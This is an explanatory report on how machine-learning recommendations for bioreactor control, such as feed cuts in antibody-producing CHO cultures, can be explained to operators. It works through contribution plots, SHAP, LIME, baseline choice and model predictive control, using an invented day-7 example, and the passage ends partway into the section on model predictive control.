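# Explaining AI control recommendations to bioreactor operators

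## What does an AI system recommend in a bioreactor, and who needs to know why?

A bioreactor is a vessel in which living cells make a product under controlled conditions. Makers of antibodies and other protein medicines often use bioreactors to grow Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells in runs that last about two weeks. During a run, someone must decide how much to feed the culture, how warm to keep it and when to stop. Software that learns from past runs can now propose changes such as a lower feed rate or a faster stirrer. Such a proposal is a recommendation if a person can accept, change or reject it. Many of these systems display a number without a reason. How much that matters depends on what the operator already knows about the culture and how much harm a bad decision does before anyone notices.

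### A fed-batch run

Antibody makers mostly run fed-batch cultures. The cells start in nutrient broth, operators add concentrated feed during the run, and the liquid stays in the vessel until harvest, apart from small samples. *Advanced glucose control strategies leveraging Raman spectroscopy for optimized mammalian cell culture* (Banner, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes a bench-scale example from University College London and AstraZeneca, in which CHO cells grew for 14 days in 7-litre glass vessels. A controller used live readings to hold temperature at 35.5 °C, pH at 7.0 and dissolved oxygen at 50% of saturation. The team drew samples to measure nearly everything else. One machine measured glucose, lactate and ammonia, another counted the living cells, and a separate laboratory method measured the titer, or product concentration.

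The team sampled twice a day, but once a day is common elsewhere. For example, Kienzle, Junghans and colleagues (2026) sampled their CHO cultures at Boehringer Ingelheim "at least once daily" in *Multivariate phase‐dependent optimization of bioprocesses boosts performance and quality*. Between samples, an operator has a few live signals and the previous day's laboratory values.

There are more possible actions than live signals. An operator can change the feed rate, add a shot of glucose, shift the temperature, move the set points for pH or oxygen, change the stirrer speed, add antifoam or harvest early. The right choice changes as the culture ages. Cells multiply quickly in the first week, then slow down and put more of their resources into making the product. Warmth favours early growth, while cooling the culture later can prolong its life. Many plants therefore lower the temperature partway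 through, though Kienzle and colleagues note that they often do so by rule of thumb.

Feeding too little glucose starves the cells, and long starvation can kill them. In the one vessel that Banner and colleagues fed by hand to a low glucose target, glucose ran out repeatedly, notably on days 3, 5, 9 and 14. When a sensor and a pump kept glucose steady instead, titer was up to 35% higher, and glycation, the unwanted attachment of sugar to the product, was up to 27% lower. Only one vessel ran at each automated setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

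Other mistakes show up much later. Three of the vessels at Boehringer Ingelheim built up lactate, an acidic waste product, late in the run. Their viability (the share of cells still alive) fell sharply and their titer stalled from day 11. Kienzle and colleagues fitted a regression to the day-14 lactate values and traced the buildup mainly to days 2 to 6, when low temperature had coincided with high oxygen. By the time the operator could see the damage, the settings responsible were a week old. Overfeeding is also hard to correct, because the operator can't take feed back out of the vessel and can only wait for the cells to consume it.

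### Layers of control

The simplest layer is the feedback loop. If pH drifts above its band, the controller bubbles in carbon dioxide; if pH drifts below, the controller adds a base. Many loops follow the PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative), which sets the size of the correction u from the gap e between the set point and the measurement:

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

A PID controller bases its correction on the gap between a measurement and its setpoint: how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants that weight these terms. Anyone who asks why a valve opened can find the answer by looking at the terms.

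A control loop needs live measurements, but these are often unavailable for glucose. A soft sensor estimates the missing quantity from something easier to measure. Banner and colleagues used Raman spectroscopy, which involves shining a laser into the culture and recording the scattered light, to collect a spectrum every 12.5 minutes. A linear model reduced each spectrum to five combined variables and used them to estimate glucose. On a run outside its training data, the model's typical error was 0.49 g/L, close to the 0.5 g/L that the team gives for standard laboratory analysers. The software also computed a 99% prediction interval, which widens when a new spectrum differs from the training data. To guard against overfeeding, the pump added glucose only if the top of that interval fell below the trigger level.

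Unlike a feedback loop or a soft sensor, model predictive control (MPC) looks ahead. It uses a model of the process to forecast the run under possible feeding plans and picks the plan that best meets a goal within set limits. It then carries out the first step of that plan and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. In their review, *Operationalizing digital twins in biomanufacturing through interoperable process analytical technology*, Satwekar, Gracieux-Singleton and colleagues (2026) cite one MPC feeding strategy that raised final protein by more than 2% over the average of past runs, and another that raised antibody production by up to 95%. They give no baseline for the larger figure, so the two can't be compared.

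Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its work before the run. An algorithm learns by trial and reward, usually in a simulator, to produce a policy that maps the state of the process directly to an action. Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, built a policy to regulate pH in an open photobioreactor, a light-driven culture exposed to changing conditions. The policy first learned from the records of a PID controller, then adjusted daily on the real process. In simulation, it reduced accumulated pH error by 8% and control effort by 54% compared with PID. The team also tested it for eight days on the real reactor. A December 2025 version, *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), describes the work as the first industrial validation of RL control in a bioprocess,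 to the team's knowledge. If so, the field is very young, and regulating pH in a photobioreactor is very different from feeding an antibody culture.

Any of these methods can drive a pump directly, in a closed loop, or display a number on a screen, as part of an advisory system. The distinction matters for explanation because nobody has to be persuaded before a closed loop acts, whereas a person using an advisory system makes the decision and bears some of the responsibility for it.

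### Predicting the operator's next move

The clearest published example of machine learning applied to operators' own decisions is *CPV of the Future* (Ondracka, Gasset and colleagues, 2023, PDA Journal of Pharmaceutical Science and Technology). The team worked with *Pichia pastoris*, a yeast they had engineered to make an industrial enzyme. The yeast makes the enzyme faster when it is short of oxygen, and in continuous cultures the team measured three to five times the normal production rate per cell. However, it is hard to keep the shortage at the right level.

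Operators did this by watching the respiratory quotient (RQ), the carbon dioxide the culture gives off divided by the oxygen it takes up. They aimed for 1.5 and tolerated 1.3 to 1.7. They slowed the stirrer when RQ was too low, so that less oxygen dissolved, and sped it up when RQ was too high. Late in a run, when the culture was dense, they had to adjust the stirrer constantly.

The team treated the task as imitating the operator. They assumed that the operator's chosen stirrer speed was ideal whenever RQ stayed in range, and discarded the data points where it did not. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 500), to predict stirrer speed from five inputs: RQ, carbon dioxide output, oxygen uptake, ethanol concentration and feed rate. The model used only the reactor's current state, not the earlier history of the run.

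When the model was trained on three past runs and tested on a fourth, its predictions followed the operator's general trend but missed by 57 rpm on average, with a bias of 38 rpm towards higher speeds. The team then trained another forest on points from all four runs and tested it on a random quarter of the points, which were held out of training. The error dropped to 5.6 rpm and the bias nearly disappeared. The second test was easier because neighbouring readings from a single run are very similar, so the model only had to fill small gaps in runs it was trained on. The 57 rpm figure is the relevant one for predicting how the model will do on a plant's next run. Ondracka and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between runs.

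The live test used the forest trained on three runs. It issued a new stirrer speed every 30 minutes for the last six hours of one run in a 5-litre fermenter. RQ stayed between 1.5 and 1.7, which was slightly high but steadier than under manual control, and the production rate was similar to that of the manual runs. This is encouraging for a model trained on so little data, but it is a single run with no parallel control, and three of the paper's eight authors work for Aizon, the company whose platform hosted the models.

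The team discarded every point outside the RQ range, which removed the moments when an operator was recovering from a bad excursion. The forest therefore learned how the culture is stirred when a run is going well, and there is little reason to trust its advice during an excursion. The study measured only the culture, so it has no data on whether an operator would have doubted a prediction or whether that doubt would have been justified.

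### Use in 2025 and 2026

BioPlan Associates (2026), a market research firm, surveyed 300 biopharmaceutical executives and 121 suppliers across 21 countries. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *Continuous upstream bioprocessing makes headway in biomanufacturing*, 38.6% of respondents had adopted or planned to adopt automated bioreactor control, compared with about 10% who had such plans in 2011. The survey also found that operator error was the most persistent cause of failed batches, which helps explain the demand. The 38.6% figure is not a measure of AI adoption, because it includes ordinary automated control and does not separate out systems that learn from data or, among those, systems that advise a person.

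The Belgian research centre imec wrote in April 2025 that the use of AI in the industry "remains limited", partly because the models are black boxes. imec develops explainable AI for factories, so it has an interest in giving that reason, and its worked examples come largely from chemical production. Banner and colleagues list other obstacles to sensor-based control, which good explanations would not remove: equipment from different makers that cannot exchange data, restrictive software, and the American rules on electronic records. Adoption of MPC has also been slow. An earlier modelling paper, *Towards advanced bioprocess optimization*, described it as "not widely used either academically or industrially", and *Halfway to Automated Feeding of Chinese Hamster Ovary Cells* found that offline samples and manual calculations were still widespread.

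Development laboratories have given algorithms more control than production plants have. In *Self-Driving Development of Perfusion Processes for Monoclonal Antibody Production*, a collaboration between the software firm DataHow and Merck, Müller, Vuillemin and colleagues let an algorithm choose experiments. GEN's *Advancing Antibody Development with Automation* describes the set-up as 24 miniature reactors running in parallel alongside a digital model of the culture. A poor choice there wastes an experiment rather than a batch of medicine. Even in development work, AI decisions under sustained human oversight will probably be more practical than full autonomy for now, according to the review *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*.

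Published examples of recommendations from machine-learning models come mostly from laboratories and pilot work, with little sign of routine use in making licensed medicines. Companies may be doing more than the public record shows, since methods and results from industrial-scale production are often proprietary, as Helleckes, Hemmerich and colleagues point out in *Machine learning in bioprocess development*.

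### One recommendation, four questions

This report uses an invented case as its running example. On day 7 of a CHO fed-batch run, glucose is at 6 g/L and lactate at 3 g/L, while the usual day 7 values at this plant are 4 and 1 g/L. The AI system recommends cutting the feed by 35%, from 40 to 26 mL/h, but gives no reason.

A glucose level of 6 g/L stands out only against this plant's own history. In *Defining Golden Batches in Biomanufacturing Processes From Internal Metabolic Activity*, the experimenters topped cultures up to that level whenever they fell below 3 g/L, and the runs in *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Predictive Digital Twins of CHO Cell Culture* were designed to stay above 5 g/L. The cells here may be getting more sugar than they can use and turning the surplus into lactate, in which case the cut makes sense. But they may also be eating less because something else has weakened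 them, or a sensor may have drifted.

The operator on shift has minutes to decide whether to act on the recommendation. She needs to know which readings prompted it, whether she can trust them, and what she risks by waiting for the next sample. If the glucose value came from a soft sensor as accurate as the one at AstraZeneca, an excess of 2 g/L would be about four times the sensor's typical error, so noise alone would be unlikely to explain it.

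The process engineer needs to know whether the model is right, and a single recommendation is little evidence either way. He can take weeks to look across many runs for signs that the model has learned an accidental pattern in its training data. The gap between 57 and 5.6 rpm in the yeast study is the kind of evidence he uses.

The quality unit is the department, independent of production, that decides whether a batch may go to patients. Its staff need to know whether they can defend the batch. If the operator accepted the cut and titer came in low, quality staff would need a record of what the system advised, what data it had, who agreed, and whether 26 mL/h lay within the approved range. They can't use a chart from the operator's screen, however persuasive, unless someone saved it.

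Months later, an inspector from a medicines regulator asks whether the company properly tested the model before relying on it. The answer depends on how the company chose its test data and what it did when the model failed. The inspector judges that answer partly by good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for medicines.

### Four terms

An interpretable model is one whose structure a trained person can read and follow. The manual feeding rule that Banner and colleagues used for their high-glucose vessels is a very small example, and it needs no separate explanation. Up to day 5, glucose below 4 g/L is raised to 6 g/L; from day 6, glucose below 6 g/L is raised to 8 g/L.

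People cannot read five hundred averaged trees this way, so they use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. Ondracka and colleagues ranked their five inputs by how much each contributed to the splits in the trees. Carbon dioxide output, oxygen uptake and feed rate ranked highest. This ranking describes the forest as a whole, while methods such as SHAP and LIME score how much each input contributed to a single output.

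Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Suppose that in the running case the model's output depended only on lactate, and would have been the same cut with glucose at its usual 4 g/L. "Lactate is high" would then be a faithful explanation, but "glucose is high" would not, even though it is true of the culture and would support the same action.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The yeast operators followed the rule that a low RQ calls for slower stirring, so a message reading "slow the stirrer, RQ is low" would have satisfied them. Yet RQ contributed almost nothing to the forest's predictions. RQ is carbon dioxide output divided by oxygen uptake, and the forest had both, so it could have gotten some of the same information from them, but the operators could not have told from the message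 whether it had.

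## How does feature attribution explain a single recommendation?

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of one output. For the feed cut on day 7, it works out how much of the 14 mL/h comes from glucose and how much from lactate. Process engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when statistical software began to raise alarms about whole batches and they had to find the sensor behind each one. The bar charts they made for this are still in use, and newer methods such as SHAP and LIME share their difficulties.

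### Alarms and contribution plots

Many reactor readings move together, so a few combined variables can stand in for all of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) builds these combinations, called components, by finding the weighted sums of readings that vary most across normal runs. *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995) applied PCA to entire batches. It laid out each past batch as one long row, with a column for every variable at every moment, and subtracted each column's average so that the model described only how batches departed from the usual course.

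The data came from a DuPont polymer reactor, with 10 variables measured at 100 time points in each of 55 batches. A first analysis with two components flagged seven batches. Five had product quality well outside the limit and two were borderline. The analysis missed three other bad batches. Laboratory quality results took 12 hours or more, so even an imperfect early warning was useful.

The software watches two statistics:

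T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_R²/λ_R

SPE = e₁² + … + e_n²

Here t₁ to t_R measure how far the batch lies along each of the R components, and λ₁ to λ_R are the usual variances of those distances. Hotelling's T-squared (T²) grows when a batch keeps to the usual relations between variables but lies unusually far from the average. Each e is the part of one reading that the components do not reproduce, so the squared prediction error (SPE) grows when the batch departs from those relations. If glucose and lactate normally rise together at the plant in the running case, high glucose with high lactate would raise T², while high glucose with low lactate would raise SPE.

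An operator can't tell from either statistic which variables to check. A contribution plot splits the statistic into one bar per variable. For SPE, each bar is that variable's squared residual, e².

Gunther, Seborg and Conner (2006), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Industrial Fed-Batch Cell Culture*, tried this on cultures from an Amgen pilot plant. They built a model from 14 variables in 19 normal batches, then applied it to one more normal batch and three that Amgen had classed as abnormal. In one abnormal batch, the tallest bar was the temperature controller's output, and the vessel had an unusual heating jacket. In another, the tallest bar was dissolved oxygen, and the oxygen controller had been malfunctioning. The third batch had a tall bar for agitation, and its agitator failed during the next period of operation. All three diagnoses matched what the engineers reported. The test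 was fairly easy because each fault mainly involved one piece of equipment.

*A Review on Applications of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey of antibody manufacturing, describes such multivariate methods as established for decades in batch monitoring. A contribution plot explains an alarm, but the operator still has to decide how to respond.

### Smearing

A bar can also rise for a variable that is behaving normally. *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring* (Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde, 2000) shows this with two temperatures and a pressure that usually move together. A two-component model was built from 45 normal batches and tested on a simulated batch in which one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through. The other temperature stayed exactly on target, yet the model gave it large residuals too. This effect, which engineers call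 smearing, occurs because the model reduces all the readings to two numbers and then rebuilds each reading from those two, so an error in one reading affects the rebuilt values of the others.

Smearing can make a working sensor look like the faulty one. Suppose the components leave one direction unexplained in the readings of three sensors, with weights of 0.8, 0.48 and 0.36 for sensors 1, 2 and 3. Sensor 3 then reads 10 standard deviations too high while the others are normal. The unexplained part of the readings is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6 along that direction, which gives residuals of 2.88, 1.73 and 1.30. The squared residuals are 8.3, 3.0 and 1.7, so sensor 1 has the tallest bar and sensor 3, the faulty one, has the shortest. A larger fault would produce the same ranking, because all three bars would grow in proportion.

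In *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2008), Alcala and Qin proposed a different way to calculate each variable's bar. The bar is the largest drop in the alarm statistic that correcting that variable alone can produce. For SPE, this equals e² divided by the fraction of a change in the variable that appears in its own residual. Alcala and Qin proved that when one sensor has a large fault, no other variable's bar can be taller than that sensor's. In 2,000 simulated faults of modest size, the tallest bar identified the faulty sensor in 90.9% of those that SPE detected, compared with 78.3% for ordinary contributions.

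The proof allows ties, as in the three-sensor example. All three corrected bars equal 13.0 because adjusting any one of the sensors would cancel the alarm completely. The data can't show which sensor is broken, and equal bars at least reflect that.

Reconstruction-based bars still smear a fault across other variables. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) simulated a biased sensor among 15 variables, and these bars correctly identified it but also rose for four others. Several faults at once are harder to isolate. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013), by Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, simulated pairs of sensor faults in a six-variable process, and none of the three kinds of contribution it tested could guarantee the right answer. Comparing each reading with its own normal value worked better.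 Contributions beat that comparison only for small faults in a single sensor.

An overfed culture, unlike a broken probe, shifts several variables at once. An operator who compares glucose and lactate with their usual day 7 values may find the problem as well as one who reads a contribution plot. Westerhuis and colleagues recommended showing engineers and operators the trajectory of the suspect variable next to its normal course. They also added control limits to the plot's bars, so that a variable whose residuals are always large isn't flagged every time.

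### Sharing out the feed cut

A recommendation raises a further difficulty if the model's inputs interact. Suppose that the system in the running case computes its change to the feed, in mL/h, from glucose G and lactate L, both in g/L:

f(G, L) = −2(G − 4) − 3(L − 1) − (G − 4)(L − 1)

Each extra g/L of glucose lowers the feed rate by 2 mL/h, each extra g/L of lactate lowers it by 3 mL/h, and the last term deepens the cut when both are high. At G = 6 and L = 3, the terms are −4, −6 and −4, which add up to the recommended cut of 14 mL/h. Anyone can read this rule without help, so it is a good example for showing what an explanation method does. The last −4 is hard to attribute because it belongs to neither input alone.

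Game theorists have long studied how to divide a joint pay-off among players who cooperate. In Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, the players join one at a time, each is credited with the change on joining, and the credits are averaged over every possible order. For a model, the inputs are the players:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i, and n is the number of inputs. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have today's readings and the rest are "absent". The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

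Two inputs can be added in only two orders. An input counts as "absent" when it is set to its usual day 7 value, so the starting point is f(4, 1) = 0.

- Glucose first: raising it from 4 to 6 moves the output from 0 to −4. Raising lactate from 1 to 3 then moves it to −14, a change of −10.
- Lactate first: the output moves from 0 to −6. Raising glucose then moves it to −14, a change of −8.

Glucose's share is therefore the average of −4 and −8, or −6 mL/h, and lactate's is the average of −10 and −6, or −8 mL/h. The shares add up to the whole cut of 14 mL/h, and the screen could show "lactate −8, glucose −6, compared with a usual day 7".

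The method splits the interaction equally, assigning −2 to each input, because of a fairness convention that has nothing to do with the biology. An operator who sees only the two bars can't tell that the combination of high glucose and high lactate lowered the model's output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties. The shares and a base value must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's share must not fall.

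This uniqueness result is often cited as a reason to prefer SHAP, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it holds only once someone has decided what it means for an input to be "absent". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that different definitions give very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". SHAP itself uses the model's expected output given the known inputs, and practical versions often assume that the inputs vary independently, which glucose and lactate do not.

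The other practical problem is the amount of computation. Two inputs give four combinations to evaluate, Amgen's 14 variables would give 16,384, and 36 variables would give about 69 billion. Software therefore samples combinations or uses shortcuts that work only for particular kinds of model.

### LIME and local slopes

LIME explains a recommendation using the model's behaviour on similar cases. As *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes, the software makes many altered copies of the case and runs the original model on each one. It weights the copies by how close they are to the real case, picks a small number of inputs, and fits a linear model to the outputs, whose coefficients are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, fast enough for a system that issues a new setting every half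 hour, as the one in the yeast study did.

On numerical readings, the procedure can be followed by hand with four copies of the day 7 case, moving glucose and lactate up or down by 0.5 g/L:

| Glucose (g/L) | Lactate (g/L) | Feed change (mL/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 3.5 | −18.75 |
| 6.5 | 2.5 | −13.25 |
| 5.5 | 3.5 | −14.25 |
| 5.5 | 2.5 | −9.75 |

The two high-glucose copies average −16 and the two low-glucose copies average −12, so the slope for glucose is −4 mL/h per g/L. The same comparison for lactate gives −5. Software that draws its copies at random would produce slopes close to these, but not identical. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this random sampling as one source of uncertainty in a LIME explanation.

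Shapley values and local slopes both describe the transparent rule correctly, but they have different uses. The Shapley values, −6 and −8 mL/h, divide the current cut, relative to a usual day, between glucose and lactate. The slopes, −4 and −5 mL/h per g/L, predict how the cut will change. If the next sample shows glucose at 7 g/L and lactate still at 3 g/L, the recommended cut will deepen by 4 mL/h. An operator who mistakes the slope of −4 for glucose's share of the cut will underestimate how much glucose contributed. A display should therefore label the bars with units, since the units are the only visible sign of the difference.

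In their original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues switched words or image patches on and off instead of nudging numbers. Doing the same with the feed rule's two inputs, where "off" means the usual value, gives four copies. Suppose the software weights the real case 1, each copy with one input off ½, and the copy with both off ¼. The fitted coefficients are then −6.7 for glucose and −8.7 for lactate, and the linear model predicts a cut of 13.6 instead of 14. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not recover Shapley values, and derived weights that do. With those weights, the same regression gives −6 for glucose and −8 for lactate.

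LIME also has a limit that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged. If the model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful straight-line explanation. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user, which would be a sensible addition to an operator's screen.

### Compared with what?

An attribution measures each input's effect relative to a baseline, which in the running case has so far been the average run. A plant could also use its best past run or yesterday's readings. Suppose the best run had 3 g/L of glucose and 1 g/L of lactate on day 7, and yesterday's sample from the current run had 6 g/L of glucose and 2 g/L of lactate. The rule and today's readings are the same for all three baselines.

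| Baseline | Rule's output there (mL/h) | Glucose's share | Lactate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| Best past run | +2 | −9 | −7 |
| Yesterday | −9 | 0 | −5 |

The main reason for the recommendation is lactate if the baseline is the average run, and glucose if it is the best run. If the baseline is yesterday, lactate is the only reason. All three explanations are accurate. Yesterday is a good baseline for an operator who has been following the culture and wants to know what has changed, but it doesn't show that glucose was already too high. The average run is a good baseline for an engineer comparing many batches. The best run is a tempting target, but a single good run may be the result of luck.

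Software may choose the baseline for the user, and zero is a poor choice here. It would compare the culture with one that has no glucose and no lactate. The resulting attributions would be −15 mL/h for glucose and −6 mL/h for lactate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

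*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues for using a reference at which the model's output is neutral when people make decisions around a particular output value. Here, "no change to the feed" is an obvious candidate for the neutral output, but many reference points satisfy it because the feed rule gives zero at all of them. These include the usual 4 g/L of glucose with 1 g/L of lactate, and also 5 g/L of glucose with 0.5 g/L of lactate. With the second reference, the shares of the same cut become −2.75 for glucose and −11.25 for lactate.

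The software can compare today's case with each of many past runs and average the results, instead of using a single reference run. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) suggests narrowing the comparison to a cluster of similar cases. For a bioreactor, these might be runs of the same cell line at the same culture age, since comparing a day 7 culture with a day 1 culture would mostly show differences due to age.

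*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with models of physical systems such as flow through porous rock, recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution. It found no meaningful difference in faithfulness scores between the two baselines it compared. If that holds for process data, a plant can't use a faithfulness test to choose its baseline. Someone has to decide which comparison the operator needs, and the words "compared with a usual day 7" should stay on the screen.

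### Histories and spectra

A model of the whole run, such as Nomikos and MacGregor's, has a separate input for each variable at each time point, not just for glucose and lactate on day 7. Attribution can then point to a time as well as a variable. This helps when the damage began days earlier, as with the lactate buildup that Kienzle and colleagues traced to days 2 to 6. If a model uses only the current state, as the yeast forest does, attribution can't assign any of the recommendation to earlier conditions.

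The chart soon has too many bars to read, so someone has to group them, and the grouping affects the shares. For example, a rule might cut the feed by 6 mL/h only if glucose was high yesterday, glucose is high today and lactate is high today. If these count as three separate inputs, each gets −2 mL/h, so glucose gets −4 mL/h in total. Grouping the two glucose readings into one input gives glucose and lactate −3 mL/h each.

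Smearing also happens across time. In the example from Westerhuis and colleagues, calculating residuals for the finished batch gave nonzero values in the first half, before anything had gone wrong. Calculating them moment by moment, as if the batch were still running, removed that error but did not correct the residuals for the temperature that was on target. Westerhuis and colleagues also warn that residuals are unreliable after the first large ones appear. The moment-by-moment method also has to guess the rest of the run, for instance by assuming that each variable will stay as far from its average as it is now.

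A spectrum poses a similar problem with wavelengths in place of time points. Soft sensors often use partial least squares (PLS), which combines the wavelengths into a few variables, as PCA does, but chooses combinations that track the quantity of interest. Analysts commonly rank the wavelengths by a score called variable importance in projection (VIP):

VIPⱼ = √( n × Σ_a s_a wⱼ_a² / Σ_a s_a )

Here n is the number of wavelengths, s_a is the variation in glucose that combination a explains, and wⱼ_a is the weight of wavelength j in that combination. The squared weights in each combination add up to 1. The squared scores average 1, so analysts often treat a wavelength that scores above 1 as important.

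Because a PLS model is linear, multiplying each wavelength's coefficient by today's departure from the average at that wavelength shows why the glucose estimate is high this morning. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a linear model these products are the SHAP values, if the inputs are independent. VIP can't explain a single estimate because it has no sign and, like the ranking of inputs in the yeast study, describes the model as a whole. For example, a wavelength with a high VIP contributes nothing today if its reading is average.

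The calculation matters for the feed cut if the 6 g/L of glucose is itself an estimate from a Raman spectrum. Glucose is 2 g/L above normal and accounts for −6 mL/h of the feed change, or −3 mL/h per g/L of excess. Suppose that 1.5 g/L of the excess comes from a region of the spectrum where glucose scatters light and 0.5 g/L from a drifting background. Multiplying each part by the change per g/L, the method Lundberg and Lee use for the layers of a neural network, assigns −4.5 mL/h to the glucose signal and −1.5 mL/h to the background. An operator who saw only "glucose −6" would have no reason to suspect the probe.

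### Attribution in bioprocess studies

In *Development of a Prediction Method of Cell Density in Autotrophic/Heterotrophic Microorganism Mixtures*, Nakanishi, Fukunishi and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to spectra of yeast mixed with a green alga. They measured how much light the mixtures absorbed at 36 wavelengths from 400 to 750 nm and trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees to estimate the density of each organism. The model explained about 85% of the variation in yeast density and 92% in algal density.

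For yeast alone, by far the largest SHAP values were at 600 nm, the wavelength laboratories already use to measure yeast density. In the mixtures, stronger absorbance at 730 and 740 nm raised the yeast estimate, while stronger absorbance at 420–450 and 660–690 nm lowered it. The alga's chlorophyll absorbs near the bands that lowered the estimate, so the model seems to have learned to subtract the alga's contribution, a sensible strategy that a chemist could check. But attributions that agree with textbook optics don't guarantee an accurate estimate. When one organism was scarce and the other plentiful, some estimates were wrong by a factor of about 30. The samples were prepared mixtures in small wells, which are much cleaner than the contents of a working bioreactor.

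*Explainable deep learning for improved real-time monitoring* describes similar work on protein A capture, a purification step after the culture in which antibodies stick to a column and are then washed off. The team used groups of neural networks to estimate the concentrations of antibody and several impurities as the product left the column. To see what the networks had learned, they hid or shuffled inputs and watched how the estimates changed. They also simulated dirty and failed sensors, a useful check that an attribution chart alone does not provide.

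Hiding one input at a time is easier to explain than a Shapley value, but the effects may not add up to the total change. In the feed rule, returning glucose to 4 g/L shrinks the cut by 8 mL/h, and returning lactate to 1 g/L shrinks it by 10 mL/h. These add up to 18 mL/h, but the cut is only 14 mL/h, because the interaction between glucose and lactate is counted in full both times.

*Solubilization of inclusion bodies*, largely from Boehringer Ingelheim, concerns another step after culture, in which chemicals dissolve clumps of protein made by bacteria. The team computed SHAP values for a model of 188 experiments and found that yield fell as total protein concentration rose. They used this pattern to write an equation that agreed reasonably well with the data. The conditions were unusually favourable because the team had planned the experiments so that the inputs varied almost independently.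 Inputs rarely vary this way in production plant records, because operators change several settings in response to the same problem.

*Data-Driven Yield Improvement in Upstream Bioprocessing of Monoclonal Antibodies* (Strüssmann, de Queiroz and Hvam, 2025) uses plant records from 65 industrial batches of one antibody, with 183 recorded variables. The best model predicted the final weight of the bioreactor's contents very well (R² = 0.978), and nutrient and tyrosine additions were among the variables most strongly correlated with that weight. Adding liquid makes the contents heavier, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Titer matters more but was hard to predict from the same data, and a ranking of inputs has little value when the model predicts poorly. The rankings also covered all the batches together, so they could help an engineer choose what to investigate but could not explain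 a single recommendation.

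## How can a controller that plans ahead say why it acts?

Feature attribution suits a model like the yeast forest, which used only the current state of the culture. A controller that plans ahead may act while every current reading is normal, because it forecasts a problem tomorrow. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25 °C. The air is at 22 °C, but strong sun is forecast, and without cooling the temperature would reach 28 °C three time steps later. Model predictive control (MPC) therefore starts cooling at once. A chart that attributes the cooling to current readings leaves out the actual reasons, which are the temperature limit and the forecast.

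An invented case with a single step shows the same problem in a bioreactor. A controller sets the feed rate u, in mL/h, once a day. Its model predicts the next day's lactate in g/L:

lactate tomorrow = 2.0 + 0.05u

The plant limits lactate to 3.5 g/L. Without this limit, the controller would choose 40 mL/h, which would take lactate to 4.0 g/L. It therefore chooses 30 mL/h, at which lactate just reaches the limit.

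Suppose the 2.0 is today's lactate of 2.5 g/L minus the 0.5 g/L that the cells will consume overnight. On a usual day lactate is 2.0 g/L, which is low enough to allow the full 40 mL/h. With a usual day as the baseline, Shapley values attribute the whole 10 mL/h cut to lactate. The arithmetic is right, but an operator who sees "lactate −10" may well object that 2.5 g/L is far below the limit.

The chart fails completely if the limit has changed. Suppose the plant lowered it from 4.0 to 3.5 g/L last night. Under the old limit, today's readings would have given a feed of 40 mL/h, so no reading can explain the change in feed. The software could treat the limit as one more input. Compared with a usual day under the old limit, the chart would then attribute −5 mL/h each to lactate and the limit, although neither change alone would have moved the feed. The operator would still have to work out that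 the two bars together reflect a lactate forecast of 4.0 g/L, which is above the new limit of 3.5.

### Reasons inside the optimisation

MPC offers better material for an explanation, because engineers have written out the problem that it solves. In the standard form that Naagarajan and colleagues use, the controller looks for the actions u₀ to u_{H−1} that

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}) + ℓ_T(x_H)

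subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k) and g(x_k, u_k, d_k) ≤ 0

Here x is the state of the process, d is the forecast of outside disturbances and H is the number of steps ahead. The process model f predicts each state from the one before, ℓ is the cost of each step, ℓ_T is the cost of the final state, and g defines the limits. Only u₀ reaches the plant before the next calculation, so u₀ is the action to explain. Software can find the reasons for u₀ in the solution, or by changing one line of the problem and solving it again.

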